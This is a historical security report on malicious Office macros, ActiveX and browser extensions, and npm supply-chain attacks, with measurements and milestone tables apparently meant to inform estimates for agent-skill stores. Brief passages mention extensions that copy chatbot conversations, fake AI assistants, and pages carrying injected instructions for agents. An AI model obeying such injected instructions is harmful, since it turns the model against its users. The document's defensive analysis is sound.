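Malicious macros came back in the 2010s. Those of the 1990s had mainly copied themselves, but the newer ones usually arrived by email in a false invoice or similar document and, if the recipient let them run, installed other malware that could steal bank details or prepare for ransomware. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Martin, 2016) described macro malware as "once again on the rise". *Disabling Office Macros to Reduce Malware Infections* (Gough, 2021) reported that Emotet, which relied heavily on macros, became one of the best-known criminal operations of this kind and that other groups imitated it. It also cited figures from the security company Netskope, in which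 macros' share of malicious Office downloads rose from 20% at the beginning of 2020 to 43% in the second quarter of 2021.

Some of these attacks used XL4, the macro language of Excel 4.0, which Microsoft kept in later versions of Excel so that old spreadsheets would still work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in 2021 the email security company Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns that used VBA (Visual Basic for Applications, the main Office macro language since 1997) and nearly as many that used XL4.

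### Defences that depended on the user

The first defence was antivirus software, which mainly recognised known viruses and so needed an update for each new one. NCSA found that 73% of PCs had some protection in 1997, up from 60% a year earlier, and ESJ reported that almost all respondents ran antivirus software continuously by the 1998 survey. Infections kept rising, although NCSA had predicted that up-to-date protection on as few as 30% of the world's PCs would nearly end the problem.

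NCSA also found no statistically significant link between a site's desktop protection and the number of viruses it encountered. This is weaker evidence against antivirus software than it seems, because scanners find viruses that would otherwise go unnoticed, so a well-protected site may report more of them.

According to Bontchev's *Possible Macro Virus Attacks and How to Prevent Them*, the makers of some early products made the more basic mistake of believing that a macro virus could spread only through macros that run automatically. Microsoft made a smaller mistake with Word 97, which had to convert older macros to its new language. The final version did not convert the most common viruses, including Concept, but the test versions lacked this check. Muttik records that several viruses got into the new format that way.

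Microsoft's first protection against unknown macros was a warning. It appeared in Word 7.0a, a revision of Office 95's Word, and then in Office 97, released in January 1997. Word 97 displayed a dialog with the warning that some macros "may contain viruses that could harm your computer". The dialog appeared for both harmful and harmless macros, so it didn't help users tell them apart. Melissa later spread through Word 97 and Word 2000, even though both had warnings. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, said that history had shown users would click on any warning dialog.

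Office 2000 added digital signatures and security levels. A signature identifies a macro's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the macro since it was signed. On the High level, Office ran only signed macros from publishers the user trusted. On Medium it asked the user, and on Low it ran everything. The High level protected users better than a warning, but a macro that ran could lower the setting, as Melissa did in Word on each machine it infected, leaving the user exposed to later viruses. Microsoft warns that Office will run every macro validly signed with a trusted certificate, so a publisher's certificate is valuable to a thief.

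Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* says macros have been off by default since Office 2003, but many users still fell victim to well-crafted documents. Later versions made it easier to turn macros back on with the Enable Content button, which was in effect another warning.

Office 2010 introduced Protected View, which opens files from the internet in a restricted, read-only mode where macros can't run. To run a document's macros, the user usually had to click once to allow editing and again to enable the content. Attackers persuaded users to make the extra click. Their documents typically told recipients that the contents were important and could be seen only by enabling macros, according to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022).

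In March 2016 Microsoft began letting company administrators block macros in all Office 2016 documents from the internet, and employees could not override the block. In October it extended this control to Office 2013 (*Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection*, 2016). Office later let antivirus programs inspect macros as they ran, which Microsoft described as part of an effort to tackle whole classes of threats.

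The administrator control was sound, but few of the people who most needed it were likely to have it. Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* pointed out that it was still off by default in early 2022. An administrator had to know about it, find out which departments relied on macros from outside, and switch it on. Microsoft also restricts such policies to its enterprise subscriptions, so a small company on the cheaper business plan can't use them.

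### The default block and its reversal

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. The block depends on a label called Mark of the Web, which Windows adds to downloads and email attachments. Office makes exceptions for trusted folders and publishers, follows any policy an administrator has set, and lets macros run in files where the user had enabled them before the change.

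Users on the preview channel began to get the block on 12 April 2022. On 6 July a Microsoft employee, Angela Robertson, said in an online reply that the company had started to reverse the change "based on feedback received", and apologised that this had begun before Microsoft told anyone (The Hacker News, 2022). Microsoft notified administrators the next day, according to BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022). On 11 July Microsoft said that the reversal was temporary and that it would make the block easier to use. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), a blog post by someone who supported the policy, describes the response from Office users as collective rage.

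The block returned on 27 July 2022. Businesses on slower update schedules received it in October 2022 or January 2023, and Microsoft Project, a planning program, got it only in August 2024. It does not apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web. On Windows, it does not affect files that arrive without the label, such as those that OneDrive's sync program downloads.

Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* remarked that Microsoft had taken closer to 25 years than 20 to introduce the default block. It took 27 years, counting from Concept. Microsoft declined to tell TechTarget why it made the change. The July protests suggest why it had waited. Many businesses used macros in files from outside, and blocking them immediately caused problems for paying customers. Microsoft had also taken the customers' side in the 1990s. According to The Independent's *Following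 the wrong script*, it insisted that people really wanted VBA, and in 1997 it made VBA standard.

### How attackers responded

Attackers quickly cut back on macros. Proofpoint found that their use in email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly (2022) reported that the number of campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October to about 21 in June. October was busier than the 2021 average, which works out at about 58 campaigns a month, but the fall from that average to June is still 64%.

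Most of this happened before the block reached most users. Microsoft had announced in October 2021 that it would turn off XL4 macros and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, so criminals had months to prepare. Proofpoint's researchers attributed the change to these announcements. *TTP Advisory* (2022), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, also described new methods in June as "forced by changes" in how Office handled macros. Large groups can distort such figures. XL4 macro use jumped in March 2022, for example, probably because the group behind Emotet was sending more campaigns.

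Attackers moved first to ISO files, which hold the contents of a whole disk, and to LNK files, which are Windows shortcuts. Campaigns using ISO files increased by over 150% in the same period. Those using LNK files rose by 1,675%, mostly because there had been so few before. ISO files were attractive because Windows labelled the container as coming from the internet but did not label the document or program inside. The block therefore had a gap from the beginning that Microsoft did not address until November 2022.

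The replacements did not last long either. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) summarises Proofpoint's data up to March 2023. Use of ISO files declined after the November fix, and use of LNK files had already peaked in June and September. Criminals tried attaching malicious web pages, then PDFs, and then files for Microsoft's note-taking program OneNote. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros used up to six methods in one month. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* concluded that no one reliable method had replaced macros, and that groups often copied each other's new techniques within weeks or months.

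ESET (2025) reported that its detections of fake CAPTCHA pages, which trick people into running harmful commands themselves, fell from over 1.6 million in the first half of 2025 to under 60,000 in the second half.

The fall in macro attacks has lasted. CyberScoop reported that macros had "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for early 2023. HP, which records malicious files that get past other defences and reach its customers' PCs, found a similar decline in Office files. eSecurity Planet reported that Office files carried 32% of malware in the third quarter of 2022, when archive files such as ZIP and RAR overtook them for the first time. HP Wolf Security (2026) reported that Word-type documents made up 7% of threats and spreadsheets 4% in the first quarter of 2026. These are shares of all threats, so growth in other kinds of attack could account for part of the fall. The figures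 also include Office files that exploit a software flaw without using a macro.

Macro attacks continue. In early 2026, HP found a campaign that sent Excel files with macros to Spanish speakers, mainly in Central America. A few months earlier, HP Wolf Security (2025) had described macro malware as an active threat where organisations had configured Office badly. Cisco Talos noted in *Threat actors using MacroPack* that users of old versions are still exposed too.

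Proofpoint counted campaigns and HP counted malicious files that its software had isolated, so none of these figures measures how many people attackers infected before and after the block. The block clearly led attackers to use macros much less. Whether it reduced total infections is unknown, because the criminals who stopped using macros kept sending malicious email.

### Milestone dates

Two of the dates below depend on how strictly one applies the tests. Concept passed the threshold for a mass outbreak before Melissa, the usual example, if a virus that spreads by itself counts as one campaign. By mid-1996 it had reached more than 10,000 machines at NCSA's 300 sites alone. Default protection could also date from Office 2003, which had macros off by default. The table uses 2022 because later versions of Office let users easily turn them back on.

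| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: public demonstration | December 1994 | DMV, a demonstration virus for Word |
| Attack: first case in the wild | July 1995 | Concept |
| Attack: first mass outbreak or large loss | By mid-1996, or March 1999 | Concept by number of machines, or Melissa as a single rapid outbreak |
| Attack: routine criminal use | Mid-2010s | Emailed documents whose macros install other malware |
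| Defence: warning | By January 1997 | Word 7.0a, then Office 97 |
| Defence: optional control | March 2016 | Administrators can block macros in files from the internet |
| Defence: on by default | July 2022 | The block returns after its reversal and reaches ordinary users of Office on Windows |
| Defence: removal of the feature | Not reached | Office still runs macros from sources the user trusts |

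## Browser plug-ins and extensions from ActiveX to today's extension stores

Microsoft introduced ActiveX in 1996 as part of Internet Explorer 3, a year after the Concept virus began to spread through Word. An ActiveX control is a program that the browser can download and run when it loads a web page. Java applets, the rival technology, ran in a sandbox, which kept them away from the user's files. ActiveX controls had no sandbox and could do virtually anything on the user's computer, as Wingfield (1997) reported in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*. Microsoft relied instead on a system of digital signatures called Authenticode. A signature helped a victim find out who had published a control, but did not make the control safe.

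On 28 January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, demonstrated a hostile ActiveX control on German television. It looked for the personal finance program Quicken and added a transfer to the payments waiting to go to the bank. Weber-Wulff (1997) explained in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* that the victim would later send the whole batch with a valid PIN and transaction number, authorising the extra transfer without the attackers having to learn either number. Wingfield wrote, less exactly, that the attack took money without the usual PIN.

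Reports disagreed about whether the victim had to consent. According to American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*, the program could arrive without the user's knowledge. Wingfield wrote that the user had to accept the unsigned control, but that people easily did so when they got lazy or frustrated with the Authenticode warning. Whether consent was needed probably depended on the browser's security settings.

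Microsoft responded with a security advice page and a campaign to educate users. Its product manager Cornelius Willis said that "you cannot take candy from strangers". Weber-Wulff, who taught computing in Berlin, discussed the problem with a class. The only solution the students could think of was to stop browsers from running any control without express permission, which they saw would defeat part of the purpose of ActiveX.

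### Pages that installed spyware

By the early 2000s, advertising companies and criminals were using web pages to install unwanted software. *A Crawler based Study of Spyware in the Web* (Moshchuk, 2006) measured how common such pages were. In each crawl, the study loaded 45,000 pages in Internet Explorer 6 on virtual machines and scanned for spyware whenever a page did something suspicious, such as starting a new program. One browser accepted every security prompt and another refused them all. Both ran on Windows XP without service packs, because most known attacks worked on old systems.

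| Pages loaded | Infected the browser that accepted | Infected the browser that refused | Domains that infected the accepting browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 2,675 (5.9%) | 690 (1.5%) | 46 (3.4%) |
| October 2005, same pages | 1,548 (3.4%) | 37 (0.1%) | 27 (2.0%) |
| October 2005, new selection | 186 (0.4%) | 92 (0.2%) | 23 (1.6%) |

A user who refused every request for consent would have avoided about three-quarters of the infections in May, but only half of those in the new October selection. The rest came from pages that exploited browser flaws and needed no consent.

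The share of infectious pages fell by 93% between May and the new October selection, while the share of infectious domains only halved. The drops differ because a few sites supplied many of the infectious pages. In May, 11 piracy sites accounted for 1,451 of the 2,675. Anyone who counts pages containing injected instructions for agents could be misled in the same way, and should count sites as well.

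The test machines did not change between May and October, so the decline must have come from fewer pages carrying attacks rather than better protection on the machines. Moshchuk suggested that anti-spyware tools and automatic Windows updates had reduced the number of people attackers could reach, and that lawsuits against spyware distributors had deterred some of them.

Firefox did much better than Internet Explorer. Only 36 of 45,000 pages infected Firefox, all with the user's consent. Firefox did not support ActiveX, but it also had 8% of the market to Internet Explorer's 83%, so attackers had less reason to target it. The pages that did infect Firefox checked which browser the visitor had, then tried an ActiveX control on Internet Explorer or a Java applet on other browsers.

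Microsoft had already changed how Internet Explorer asked for consent to install ActiveX controls. *Fine-Tune Your Web Site for Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Microsoft, 2004) explains that the browser would now show an Information Bar at the top of the page and display the installation prompt only if the user clicked the bar or an icon on the page. Previously, users had to answer the prompt before they could continue, and many presumably clicked Yes to get rid of it. With the new design, they could ignore the bar and nothing would be installed. Updates to an installed control skipped the bar if the same publisher had signed them.

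### Java, Flash and exploit kits

The Information Bar did little to protect people from flaws in plug-ins they had already installed. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reported that Google had crawled billions of pages over ten months and found more than three million addresses that started a malicious download. About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one result that Google had labelled malicious. This percentage measures exposure at most, since an infection required the searcher to click the malicious result and have vulnerable software.

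Criminals increasingly bought or rented exploit kits, programs that check a visitor's browser and plug-ins for known flaws and exploit one they find. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, became the best known. Java and Flash were good targets because each ran in several browsers and many people were slow to update them. In early 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 600,000 Macs, mostly through a flaw in Java. Oracle had fixed the flaw in February, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and did not release the fix until April.

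In January 2013, after attackers began using another new flaw in Java, the US government advised people to disable it in their browsers. Browser makers adopted click-to-play, which leaves a plug-in's content inactive until the user clicks it. Firefox applied it to Java by default from December 2013. Exploit kits usually hid their content in an invisible part of an ordinary page, so users had no reason to click. Macro warnings lacked this advantage because criminals' documents told readers what to click and why.

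Restrictions on Java pushed attackers to Flash, and by 2015 most of the flaws the leading exploit kits used were in Flash. Exploit kits declined sharply in 2016. Better browsers probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because the most successful kit, Angler, also disappeared that June, around the time Russian police arrested a group of cybercriminals.

Google announced in September 2013 that it would phase out NPAPI, the interface that plug-ins used in Chrome. It began blocking most NPAPI plug-ins in January 2014, switched the interface off by default in April 2015 and deleted it that September. Java then stopped working in Chrome, but Flash kept working because Chrome had its own copy, which updated automatically and ran inside a sandbox.

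Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would retire Flash. Chrome turned Flash off by default in July 2019 and removed it in January 2021, shortly after Adobe's support ended. By then browsers could play video and animation themselves, and the iPhone had never run Flash, so most websites already had a replacement. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, still runs ActiveX in a compatibility mode for companies with old internal sites.

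### Chrome's permissions and the threat they addressed

Early Firefox extensions had as much power as plug-ins. In November 2009 researchers published attacks on several popular extensions with an estimated 30 million downloads between them. Slashdot's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities In Firefox Extensions* noted that Firefox fully trusted extensions and that one extension could silently modify another.

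Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than the full set of powers they received. They proposed a different design, which Google adopted for Chrome:

- An extension lists the powers and websites it needs in a file called a manifest, and Chrome asks the user to approve them.
- The part of an extension that touches web pages is separate from the part that holds its main powers, so a hostile page that takes over the first does not automatically get the second.
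- Extensions and pages run in what Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, called "isolated worlds". They can see and change the same page but can't reach into each other's programs.

Barth and colleagues designed these protections for well-meaning developers whose mistakes a hostile website could exploit. Chrome extensions had such mistakes too. Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed 100 of them for *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012) and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. But the design offers much less protection against a malicious developer. A coupon finder has to read shopping pages to work, and a user who approves that access also enables a dishonest developer to spy on purchases.

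Dishonest authors soon began publishing add-ons. In July 2010 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, withdrew one called Mozilla Sniffer that sent users' passwords to an outside server. People had downloaded it about 1,800 times.

### How malicious extensions got past review

Stores check extensions before listing them, but an extension can change after it has passed. The simplest way attackers have exploited this is to publish a harmless extension, wait for it to attract users, and then add malicious code in an update that needs no permissions beyond those users have already approved.

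Buying an extension saves the attacker the work of attracting users. In January 2014 Google removed Add to Feedly and Tweet This Page, whose new owners had used updates to insert advertising into web pages. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) gives the example of The Great Suspender, a popular tool for saving memory. Its developer sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in February 2021, when it had about two million users.

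Attackers can also hijack an extension by stealing its developer's account, as they do with npm packages. In the summer of 2017, they used phishing emails to take control of several Chrome extensions, including Web Developer, which had about a million users. Chrome identifies an extension by an ID derived from the publisher's public key. The ID stays the same through every update, so it doesn't show whether the same person wrote the new version.

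Until Google changed the rules, an extension could also download some of its code from a server each time it ran. The author could then change what the extension did without submitting an update, and reviewers saw only the code in the package.

### Measuring the stores

The longest early record is *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), in which Google staff described WebEval, the system that screened the Chrome store. Over three years, WebEval helped Google find 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all those submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. WebEval's reported detection rate was 96.5%, which excludes malicious extensions that nobody ever recognised. Fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped immediate detection, but they reached more than 50 million users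 and so did most of the damage.

In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) studied the store from outside Google, using ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. They identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for containing malware by May 2023. Google removed them an average of 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, stayed in the store for eight and a half years after its last update.

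The 25-minute median and the 380-day mean are compatible because they cover different sets of extensions. Jagpal and colleagues included all malicious submissions, even those Google caught almost immediately. Hsu and colleagues included only extensions that stayed in the store long enough to appear in a daily copy, and a few very old ones raise a mean considerably. They considered 380 days a lower bound, since an extension may have been malicious before its last update. The figure could also be too high for some extensions, because one that downloaded its code could have turned malicious long after that update.

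Hsu and colleagues estimated that extensions containing malware had 280 million users. This total adds up the users each extension had when it was removed, so someone with three of them counts three times. Users were again unevenly distributed. The average extension had 27,000 users, but three-quarters had 5,000 or fewer.

The number of extensions is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One group of 863 nearly identical extensions, most of which changed the wallpaper on new tabs, came largely from a single developer. Google removed almost all of them in the first five days of October 2020. A monthly chart would show a large rise in malware that month, although only enforcement had changed.

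Store reviewers seem to have made little use of such similarities. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with the same background code. Google removed three of them for breaking its policies, on three separate dates between January and March 2023, although none of the three had changed in that time. User ratings didn't help identify malware either. Malware that had ratings scored a median of almost exactly 5 out of 5, the same as harmless extensions.

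Automatic detection outside Google has had mixed results. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, trained three detectors on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 that were probably harmless. The best detector was right 98% of the time on extensions held back from the same collection. The researchers then tried the detectors on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023. All three flagged the same 1,131 as malicious, an implausibly high number. Google had since removed 28 of these for malware, and a manual review of 200 others found 40 more. These 68 extensions had over 13 million users.

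Rosenzweig and colleagues attributed the poor result to concept drift, in which extensions change over time and a detector trained on old ones becomes less accurate. They confirmed the effect by testing how detectors would have performed over four years. Commercial products did worse. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 security products, only 293 of the 7,140 known malicious extensions triggered an alarm from any product.

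Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 extensions that had appeared between January and mid-September 2025 and had AI-related words in their names or descriptions. Combining automatic signals with human review, they found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions. They added 187 from earlier reports, and 29 of the combined 341 posed as generative AI tools. Some imitated ChatGPT, Perplexity or DeepSeek and redirected users' searches.

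| Study | Extensions counted | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues | All submissions over three years | 9,523 | Nearly 10% |
| Hsu and colleagues | About 253,000 listed between July 2020 and May 2023 | 10,426 | 4.1% |
| Rosenzweig and colleagues | 35,462 published or updated in 2023 and still listed that November | At least 68 | 0.2% |
| Seetharam and colleagues | 5,551 new AI-themed extensions in 2025 | At least 154 | 2.8% |

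These shares measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The first includes extensions that Google stopped almost at once, while the third covers only those that Google had not yet caught. The last comes from a fashionable category that attracts impostors. For a new store, such as one for agent skills, the first figure is the best starting estimate of how much of what people submit will be malicious, and the second of how much will get through to the listings. Both estimates assume screening as good as Google's. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated the vetting of browser extensions as moderate and that of skills as minimal, so the second figure may be too low for skills.

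### Cyberhaven and later campaigns

Cyberhaven helps businesses prevent data leaks, partly through a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, one of its employees received an email that seemed to come from the Chrome store and said the extension was at risk of removal. The employee followed the instructions and unknowingly gave an outside application permission to publish new versions of the extension. Multi-factor authentication on the employee's account did not prevent this, because the attackers never had to log in as the employee.

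The attackers' version passed the store's review and started reaching browsers early on 25 December. Cyberhaven discovered it late that evening and withdrew it within an hour. During the roughly 25 hours it was available, the extension collected login data, mainly for Facebook advertising accounts.

The same attackers had targeted other developers. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites early news reports of 16 hijacked extensions. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) puts the total number of users of the extensions involved at 2.6 million. These users were potentially exposed, but the malicious code reached only browsers that were running and updated while it was available. The number of people who lost data is unknown.

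Several larger campaigns followed. *Beware EviLLM* describes one, disclosed in early 2025, in which attackers added malicious code to harmless extensions with at least 3.2 million users. In July 2025 the security company Koi reported 18 extensions for Chrome and Edge that tracked the browsing of 2.3 million users. In December Koi described a group it called ShadyPanda, whose extensions had 4.3 million users. Some of these extensions had been legitimate for years before an update made them malicious.

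Conversations with AI chatbots became a target at about the same time. Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with over six million Chrome users, had been copying its users' chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since an update in July 2025. It and related extensions from the same publisher had about eight million users. Urban VPN Proxy also carried the store's "Featured" badge, which Google gives to extensions that meet its recommended practices. The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection, so it is debatable whether this was an attack or an unusually intrusive business. Two fake AI assistants reported around the start of 2026 were more clearly attacks. They had about 900,000 users and sent copies of ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server.

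These reports mostly give user counts because losses are rarely known. An exception is Trust Wallet, an extension for storing cryptocurrency. In December 2025, attackers published a malicious version and stole about $8.5 million from some 2,500 wallets. The company believed the attackers had obtained its publishing key through a worm that spread in npm packages. The attack affected far fewer people than Urban VPN Proxy but did much more measurable harm, so a forecast based only on user counts would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

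### What the store's defences changed

Google's first major restriction on extensions came in May 2014, when Chrome on Windows began accepting only those from the official store, with exceptions for developers and for companies that manage their employees' browsers. Previously, other programs and websites could install extensions that Google had never checked. The rule gave Google a single place to inspect extensions and a way to withdraw them from everyone.

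Some attackers responded by tricking people into using the exception for developers. Seetharam and colleagues list several campaigns of this kind, including one that stole credit card details. Other attackers put more effort into getting their extensions into the store.

Reviewing software where it is distributed can work well. Moshchuk found that the share of programs on CNET's download site containing spyware fell from 4.6% in May 2005 to 0.3% in October, after the site started scanning submissions. Extension stores face a harder problem, because a useful extension and a harmful one may differ only in where they send data.

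Attackers also adjust to the review process. Malware in Hsu and colleagues' collection often requested access to many separate Google addresses instead of all websites. The researchers suggested that attackers did this to avoid the closer review that broad access triggers. However, one large group of near-identical extensions accounted for much of the pattern.

Google's most ambitious change was Manifest V3, a new set of rules for how extensions work. It requires an extension to include all its code in the package that reviewers see, and forbids it to turn text into code while running. Extensions such as ad blockers could previously examine each network request and decide whether to block or alter it. Under Manifest V3, they usually give Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Ad blocker developers objected that this made their products less effective.

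The change from Manifest V2 to V3 took years. Google announced it in 2019 and stopped accepting new V2 extensions in January 2022, but Hsu and colleagues found that almost 62% of extensions still used V2 in July 2023, after Google had postponed the deadline several times. Chrome stopped running V2 extensions for everyone in mid-2025, and by that September about 77% of extensions had moved to V3, according to Rosenzweig and colleagues.

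Manifest V3 prevents authors from bypassing review by sending an extension new code from a server. But authors can still submit malicious code and hope that reviewers miss it, as the Cyberhaven attackers did, and extensions can still read pages that the user has let them read. Seetharam and colleagues found that attackers had begun to use the new system of advance rules to redirect users' traffic. *Beware EviLLM* describes a demonstration extension that interferes with ChatGPT and needs access only to the clipboard, ChatGPT's page and the attacker's server. These permissions are less sensitive than those of many earlier malicious extensions.

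### Milestone dates

Several dates for attacks on plug-ins are the latest possible dates, because early studies counted malicious pages rather than victims. For example, ActiveX spyware reached users before Moshchuk's first measurement in May 2005. The Information Bar and click-to-play count as warnings, like Word's macro dialog. Defence dates from 2014 onwards refer to Chrome, the most widely used browser by then.

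| Milestone | Plug-ins | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: public demonstration | By January 1997: the Chaos Computer Club's ActiveX control | November 2009: attacks on flaws in Firefox extensions |
| Attack: first case in the wild | By May 2005: pages that installed spyware | By July 2010: Mozilla Sniffer |
| Attack: first mass outbreak or large loss | By April 2012: Flashback | By early 2015: the extensions that escaped Google's screening |
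| Attack: routine criminal use | By 2012: exploit kits | By early 2015: three years of malicious submissions to Chrome's store |
| Defence: warning | 1996: Authenticode prompts | By 2009: Chrome's permission prompts |
| Defence: optional control | By 1997: Internet Explorer settings that turn ActiveX off | By 2011: company policies that restrict extensions in Chrome |
| Defence: on by default | April 2015 for most plug-ins, July 2019 for Flash | May 2014: store-only installation on Windows |
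| Defence: removal of the feature | September 2015 for most plug-ins, January 2021 for Flash | Not reached, though Chrome dropped Manifest V2 in 2025 |

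## Malicious npm packages and the registry's defences

The npm registry opened in 2010 and grew without the kind of review that Chrome's store gives extensions. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2019 that anyone with an account could publish a package with a single command. To use the package, another developer lists it in a project file, along with either one exact version or a range of acceptable versions, such as anything from 2.1 up to 3.0. npm chooses a version that fits, usually the newest, and does the same for the package's own dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. It then downloads the whole set. Before npm version 12, it also ran any install scripts automatically.

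Version ranges let a malicious release spread quickly, because projects pick it up at their next installation without anyone choosing it. A lock file, which records the exact versions from an earlier installation, prevents this until someone updates the file. But many projects use a bot that proposes updates as they appear. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 56% of the update schedules for Dependabot, GitHub's bot, were daily.

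The average number of outside dependencies in a JavaScript project has also grown, from about 670 to over 1,100, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Projects in PHP or Python have about 60.

### How far one account reaches

Zimmermann and colleagues measured the influence of individual maintainers using data on every npm package up to April 2018, when there were 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. They defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and a maintainer's reach as the number of packages that depend on at least one package the maintainer can publish. The number of maintainers with a reach of more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018.

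The researchers also estimated how many accounts an attacker would need to control to reach most of the registry. They started with the most influential maintainer and repeatedly added whoever brought in the most packages not yet covered. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of npm. This procedure doesn't always find the smallest group, so the true minimum may be lower.

Reach measures potential damage. It counts packages whose users have locked an older version, and it gives a package that nobody installs the same weight as a popular one. The exact numbers are also out of date, since npm now has over 3.57 million packages, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). The concentration of influence helps defenders as well as attackers. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers could halve the risk from compromised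 accounts.

### Lookalike names and hijacked packages

In March 2016 CERT published a warning based on the work of Sam Saccone, who had shown how a worm could spread through npm. The worm's install script would use the credentials of each developer it infected to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. npm decided that install scripts were useful enough to justify the risk. A worm of this kind first spread in the wild more than nine years later.

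The first attackers relied on developers mistyping package names. In the summer of 2017 someone published packages with names very close to those of popular ones, such as crossenv for cross-env. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) traced 36 packages to this campaign. The attacker published 11 within 15 minutes on 19 July and the other 25 within 30 minutes on 1 August. The packages collected settings, which often include passwords, from the developer's machine. The crossenv package had about 700 downloads, but many came from services that automatically copy everything on the registry, and npm estimated that at most 50 people had installed it.

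Attackers reached far more people once they began hijacking packages that already had users. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking code. Its install script looked for npm tokens, which let software publish packages without a person present. npm estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, and cancelled every token issued before the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues found that over 100,000 packages relied on eslint-scope, including those that used it only during development, and that 347 packages had an even greater reach.

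Later that year, someone took over event-stream by asking the original developer to let them maintain it, according to Ohm and colleagues. About 1,600 packages used event-stream directly, and it averaged 1.5 million downloads a week. The malicious code stayed encrypted unless it was running inside one particular cryptocurrency wallet, so very few of those downloads could have led to a theft.

In October 2021 attackers hijacked ua-parser-js, which websites use to identify a visitor's browser. The malicious versions mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords, and were available for about four hours. The package had over seven million downloads a week, or roughly 170,000 in an average four hours. Fewer machines than that must have been infected, because lock files kept many projects on older versions and one machine can download a package repeatedly. Two weeks later, attackers took over coa and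 rc. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) describes both as inactive packages and warns that inattentive maintainers are a security threat.

### The worms of 2025 and 2026

On 8 September 2025 a maintainer of chalk, debug and other widely used packages entered their login details on a fake npm site, after receiving an email telling them to update their two-factor settings. The attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages with more than two billion weekly downloads between them. The malicious code was written to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through websites that included the packages. Developers noticed within about two hours, and early estimates put the amount stolen at about $1,000 or less.

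A week later researchers found Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread much as Saccone had described and infected more than 500 packages. A second version followed in November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count by the security company Datadog of 796 infected packages with over 20 million weekly downloads. This version was programmed to destroy the user's files if it could neither steal credentials nor spread. Trust Wallet believed that the worm exposed the publishing key used in the $8.5 million theft from users of its browser extension.

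The largest attack of early 2026 involved a single package, axios, which programs use to communicate over the web. On 31 March an attacker used its lead maintainer's account to publish two versions that installed a remote-control program. Both versions were available for about three hours. Tenable's *Supply chain attack on Axios npm package* links the attack to a group associated with North Korea.

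Reported figures for axios's weekly downloads varied widely. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gave over 3 million, the United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* about 100 million, and Techzine's *axios npm package compromised posing a new supply chain threat* over 300 million. An estimate of exposure based on these figures could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100. The middle figure implies about 1.8 million downloads of all versions during the attack.

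Several more attacks followed. Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any* lists a Shai-Hulud attack on dozens of packages from AntV, a family of charting tools, and one on 17 June that produced over 286 malicious versions of 57 packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building agents.

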